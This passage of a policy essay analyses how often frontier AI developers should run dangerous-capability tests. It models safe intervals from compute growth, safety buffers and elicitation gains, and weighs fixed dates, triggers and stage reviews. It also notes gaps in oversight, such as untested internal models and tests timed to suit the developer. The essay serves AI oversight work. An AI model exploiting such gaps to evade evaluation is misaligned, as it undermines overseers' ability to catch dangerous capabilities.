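Running the full battery at every checkpoint is cheaper overall if a missed change causes more than $25 million of harm on average. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts $1 billion in damage from one incident as severe. A 1-in-40 chance that a missed change leads to such an incident would be enough to reach that average. This assumes the full battery would have caught the change and the developer would have acted in time, so the real advantage of full testing is smaller. Most of the harm would fall on people other than the developer, which keeps the money it saves by testing less.

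Running the same light test again two weeks later may not help. If the first run missed the change by bad luck, the second will probably catch it. But if none of the test's tasks involves the new ability, every later run will miss it too, until a different alarm leads to a full battery. With five alarms a year, the wait averages a little over two months, and it could be much longer if the alarms come close together.

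A developer can reduce this risk by making the light test more sensitive and accepting more false alarms. Each false alarm costs $421,000 in this example, so a missed change that causes $25 million of harm costs as much as about 59 false alarms.

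## How long the interval can be: fixed dates against triggers

How long a developer can safely wait between full test batteries depends on how fast its models improve, how large its safety buffer is, how much elicitation might improve in the meantime, and how long it needs to test and respond. A short formula relates these quantities, but nobody knows any of them precisely. The numbers below are therefore illustrative, though they show which assumptions matter most.

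### A simple bound

In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm level, so the developer finds nothing and training continues until the next test. Let

- g be the factor by which effective compute grows in a year
- B be the safety buffer, the factor in effective compute between the alarm level and the danger level
- e be the elicitation gain that people might find after the test, expressed as an equivalent factor of effective compute
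- T be the time until the next test starts, in years
- d be the time the developer needs to run that test and act on it, in years

When the developer has acted on the next test, T + d years have passed. Effective compute has grown by a factor of g^(T + d), and better elicitation has added a factor of e. The model is still short of danger if

e × g^(T + d) ≤ B

Taking logarithms and solving for T gives the longest safe interval:

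T ≤ ln(B ÷ e) ÷ ln(g) − d

Suppose training compute grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, which are rough estimates of the industry's recent pace. Then g is 5 × 3 = 15. With the sixfold buffer from Anthropic's 2023 policy and no elicitation gain, the bound before subtracting d is

ln(6) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.66 years, or 7.9 months

Efficiency may be growing faster than that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale and finds efficiency gains higher than earlier estimates, though broadly consistent with them. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, g is 30. The table gives the longest safe interval in months for both growth rates, before and after allowing a month for testing and response.

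| Elicitation gain | g = 15 | g = 15, less a month | g = 30 | g = 30, less a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | 7.9 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | None | 0.6 | None |

"None" means that no interval is short enough, because the model could pass the danger level during the month of testing. Doubling the growth rate of efficiency shortens the interval by only a fifth. An elicitation gain of 5 shortens it to almost nothing, and most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey exceeded that gain.

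If effective compute grows 15-fold a year (g = 15), it doubles in about three months and quadruples in about six. OpenAI's former doubling rule and Anthropic's original three-month rule would therefore have required tests about equally often. The two conditions in Anthropic's 2024 rule, a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements, would have been met at almost the same time.

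A six-month interval plus a month of testing lets effective compute grow 4.9-fold:

15^(7/12) ≈ 4.9

With a sixfold buffer, that leaves room for only a 1.2-fold elicitation gain. A twofold gain would need a buffer of about tenfold, and a fivefold gain about 24-fold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't publish the size of their buffers, so outsiders can't do this calculation for them.

### Where the bound goes wrong

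The formula may count some improvements twice. Researchers who estimate efficiency from benchmark scores generally measure models after post-training, so part of the gain from better fine-tuning is already in g. Adding it again in e makes the interval too short.

Treating e as a single factor is also crude, since people have more time to find new methods in a long interval than in a short one. If elicitation gains instead accumulate at a steady factor of 2 a year, they belong in the growth rate, which raises g from 15 to 30 and the bound from 4.9 months to 6.3. For a released model whose weights don't change, elicitation is the only source of growth, so the interval depends entirely on how fast people find better methods.

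Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because effective compute measures it poorly. A run that trains a model on programming problems might make it much better at hacking, while a run that uses the same amount of compute to train it to answer customers politely might not. A developer could record the same small rise in effective compute for both.

The bound also assumes smooth growth. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the industry's trend in cybersecurity. At g = 15, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.9 in seven months. If hacking ability followed effective compute, one such jump would use up most of a sixfold buffer.

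Finally, the pace of AI progress can change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup.

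If each point on Anthropic's benchmark index corresponds to a fixed multiple of effective compute, a pace 1.9 times as fast divides the bound by 1.9. The 7.9 months become 4.2 and the 4.9 months become 2.6, before subtracting time for testing.

### A check against time horizons

Outsiders can't observe a company's effective compute, but they can compare its released models on public measures. One is METR's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time.

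In the original paper, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al. (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later added more tasks and found faster growth in recent years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before METR's November update.

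| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Four months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 88.6 days (since 2024) | 2.0 times | 4.2 times |

Under a six-month rule, a developer might test a model with a horizon of eight hours (one working day) and next test one with a horizon of 23 to 33 hours (three or four working days).

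These factors can't go straight into the formula, because a doubling of the horizon isn't a doubling of effective compute. Equal multiples of the horizon aren't equally hard to achieve either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time taken barely predicts how hard the task is for a model. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some models from 2024 had horizons of only a few minutes, so part of the rapid growth since then may come from this easier range.

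The measure is also least reliable for the most capable models, which matter most. In January, METR's set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the times for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of what it couldn't do. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

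METR released its newest update on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

Models made less progress on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A growth rate measured on programming tasks may therefore overstate how fast models are approaching a threshold for a capability that also requires judgement, such as automating AI research.

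Estimates of the growth rate are more reliable than estimates of any one model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the estimated doubling time changed by no more than 10%. If the doubling time is four months, the time horizon grows 2.8 times in six months, and a 10% error in the doubling time would put that growth between 2.6 and 3.2 times.

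The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error. ErnestScribbler also points out that the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a bias the available data can't rule out.

This makes time horizons more useful for scheduling tests at fixed intervals than for triggering them. A developer can base the interval on the trend in horizons, because errors that affect all the models equally cancel out. But a rule that required a test whenever the horizon doubled would be almost impossible to apply to a model whose horizon might be 5 hours or 66.

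### The case for fixed dates

A fixed date makes compliance easy to check, as Anthropic's report of its three-day overrun showed. It also requires a test even when nobody has noticed a change, whereas a measured trigger fails in that case. Fixed dates also give outside testers time to prepare. A laboratory can recruit volunteers for a July trial if it knows the date in January, but not if a benchmark result triggers the trial without warning.

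*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that regular reviews of whether companies follow their frameworks give outsiders more assurance than reviews on dates the company chooses, because a company may ask for a review only when it expects to do well. The same applies to capability tests, since a developer could wait for a convenient checkpoint.

But a known date can distort behaviour. The same work warns of "review-time behavior", in which staff change their practices around an expected review. A developer that must test on 1 January and 1 July could start a large reinforcement learning run on 2 January and use the resulting model internally for months before the next tests. Even if nobody plans around the calendar, a jump in capability in February would go untested until July.

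Deadlines can also lead to rushed tests, as Anthropic said its three-month rule had done. One remedy is to set the date when testers must take a checkpoint and begin, instead of the date when they must finish. They could then take an extra week to fix poor elicitation without breaking the rule. The policy would still need a final deadline, and restrictions on the model until the results were ready, because otherwise the developer could put off finishing the tests indefinitely.

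### The case for triggers

A trigger follows the thing that makes a test result out of date. If a policy requires a test each time effective compute grows by a factor m, the model stays within the buffer as long as

m ≤ B ÷ (e × g^d)

With a trigger, the developer has to forecast growth only during the test, rather than over a whole year. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year (g = 15), it grows by a factor of about 1.25 during a month-long test. With a sixfold buffer, a fourfold trigger then leaves room for a 1.2-fold elicitation gain, and a doubling trigger leaves room for a 2.4-fold gain.

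A trigger based on effective compute has an advantage over a fixed date when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year (g = 15), it rises 3.9-fold in six months. At 1.9 times that pace, it rises 13-fold. A six-month rule would then allow far too much growth between tests, whereas a fourfold trigger would require tests roughly every three months instead of every six.

Someone still has to measure the change and report it honestly, and Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard that can be. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached it. METR then estimated that by October progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

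The threshold is well inside that range. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so if the threshold counts only that part, the central estimate might be just below it. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as writing that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appears to have already crossed the threshold.

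Anthropic could still have been right in August, since METR's conclusion is about October and Anthropic finished training more capable models in between. But the case shows why it matters who judges the pace, because it looks different with and without Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and share its main conclusions, but readers can't check how it reached them.

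The measurement was also slow. If a developer needed 11 weeks to decide whether it had met a trigger, d would be at least two and a half months, which is about half of the 4.9 months available with an elicitation gain of 2 and g = 15.

Triggers work better if they rely on records instead of estimates. A developer can log the end of each post-training run, the raw compute used and the day staff get access to a model, and an auditor can check all three. These records are only rough signs of a change in dangerous capabilities, so they are better for triggering light tests than full batteries.

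### The case for stage reviews

A stage review puts the test just before a decision that the results can change. If a test finds a model dangerous the week before release, the developer can still keep it back or add safeguards. A calendar test might produce the same result a month after release, when the developer can only limit the damage. According to the work on compliance reviews, event-based reviews can also turn "review-time behavior" into an advantage, because people are then most careful when the risk is highest.

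As with OpenAI's reviews, the drawback is that nothing limits how long a model can stay in one stage. A developer under pressure to release also has a reason to keep the review short, because longer testing delays the product.

A review tied to release is even weaker for models that the developer keeps for internal use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed three unreleased models between July and October 2026. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A policy that required tests only before public release would not have required testing any of the three, although the company was already using them to build AI. A review before internal use, combined with a waiting period like Anthropic's, closes much of this gap.

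### Medical devices: agreeing on the test before the update

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a related problem with AI in medical devices. Manufacturers may want to retrain their software after the FDA has authorised it, and a full application for each change would take time. They can therefore submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their original application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the FDA authorises the planned changes in advance, so manufacturers can make them without applying again.

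The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, how the company will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays and plans to retrain it each year on images from more hospitals. Its plan might require each new version to find at least 95% of the tumours in a set of 2,000 images not used to train it. The company can release any version that passes. The plan doesn't cover changing the software to detect broken ribs as well.

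The plan attaches a particular test to each kind of change, rather than fixing an interval or a general trigger. Frontier developers could use the same approach to decide what counts as a material update. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now make that judgement after they have built the update, when they may already want to release it. They could instead specify in advance that a reinforcement learning run on programming tasks requires a certain set of hacking tests, and that a score above 50 leads to a full battery of tests.

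But the comparison fails in several ways. A device has a defined purpose, so its manufacturer can list the changes it expects to make and measure whether the device still does its job, whereas a general-purpose model can gain abilities that nobody planned. A good test result also means something different. The X-ray software passes by showing that it can find tumours, while a frontier model passes a danger test by not doing something, which may be only because the testers didn't elicit its full ability.

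A change control plan also covers changes that the manufacturer makes, whereas people outside an AI company can raise a model's measured ability without altering the model. The FDA reviews each plan before the device goes on sale, but frontier developers don't need a US regulator to approve their test schedules, and those who follow the EU's Code choose their own trigger points.

### Combining dates and triggers

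*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) recommends setting the frequency of tests by both the relative change in effective compute and fixed time periods. Stelling and colleagues based SaferAI's scoring criteria on this approach and give six months as an example interval. A compute trigger accounts for further training, which can happen quickly, and a fixed interval covers improvements that training compute doesn't measure.

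Fixed dates also limit the harm from a bad trigger. If a developer measures effective compute wrongly or sets too high a bar for a "material" change, the mistake lasts only until the next fixed date. This works only if triggers can bring a test forward but never postpone it. The EU's exception for unchanged models breaks this rule, because a developer can skip the scheduled update based on its own finding that nothing has changed.

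A reasonable schedule would require a full battery of tests at least every three months, counted from the date of the last checkpoint that had a full battery. Human trials could run once a year, since they take too long to repeat each quarter. Developers would run light tests each time effective compute doubled and at the end of each post-training run, and an alarm would bring the next full battery forward. They would also hold a stage review before internal use and another before release. For a released model that hasn't changed, the quarterly battery would be worthwhile only if testers used the newest prompts, tools and scaffolds.

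Three months is a judgement, but the formula gives it some support. If testing takes a month, effective compute at g = 15 grows about 2.5-fold between one test and the response to the next, so a sixfold buffer leaves room for a 2.4-fold gain from elicitation. At g = 30, that room falls to 1.9-fold. At 1.9 times the pace of g = 15, the pace implied by METR's estimate for Anthropic, it falls to 1.1-fold. A developer improving that fast would need a larger buffer or a shorter interval, but it could not shorten the interval much while a full battery of tests still took a month.
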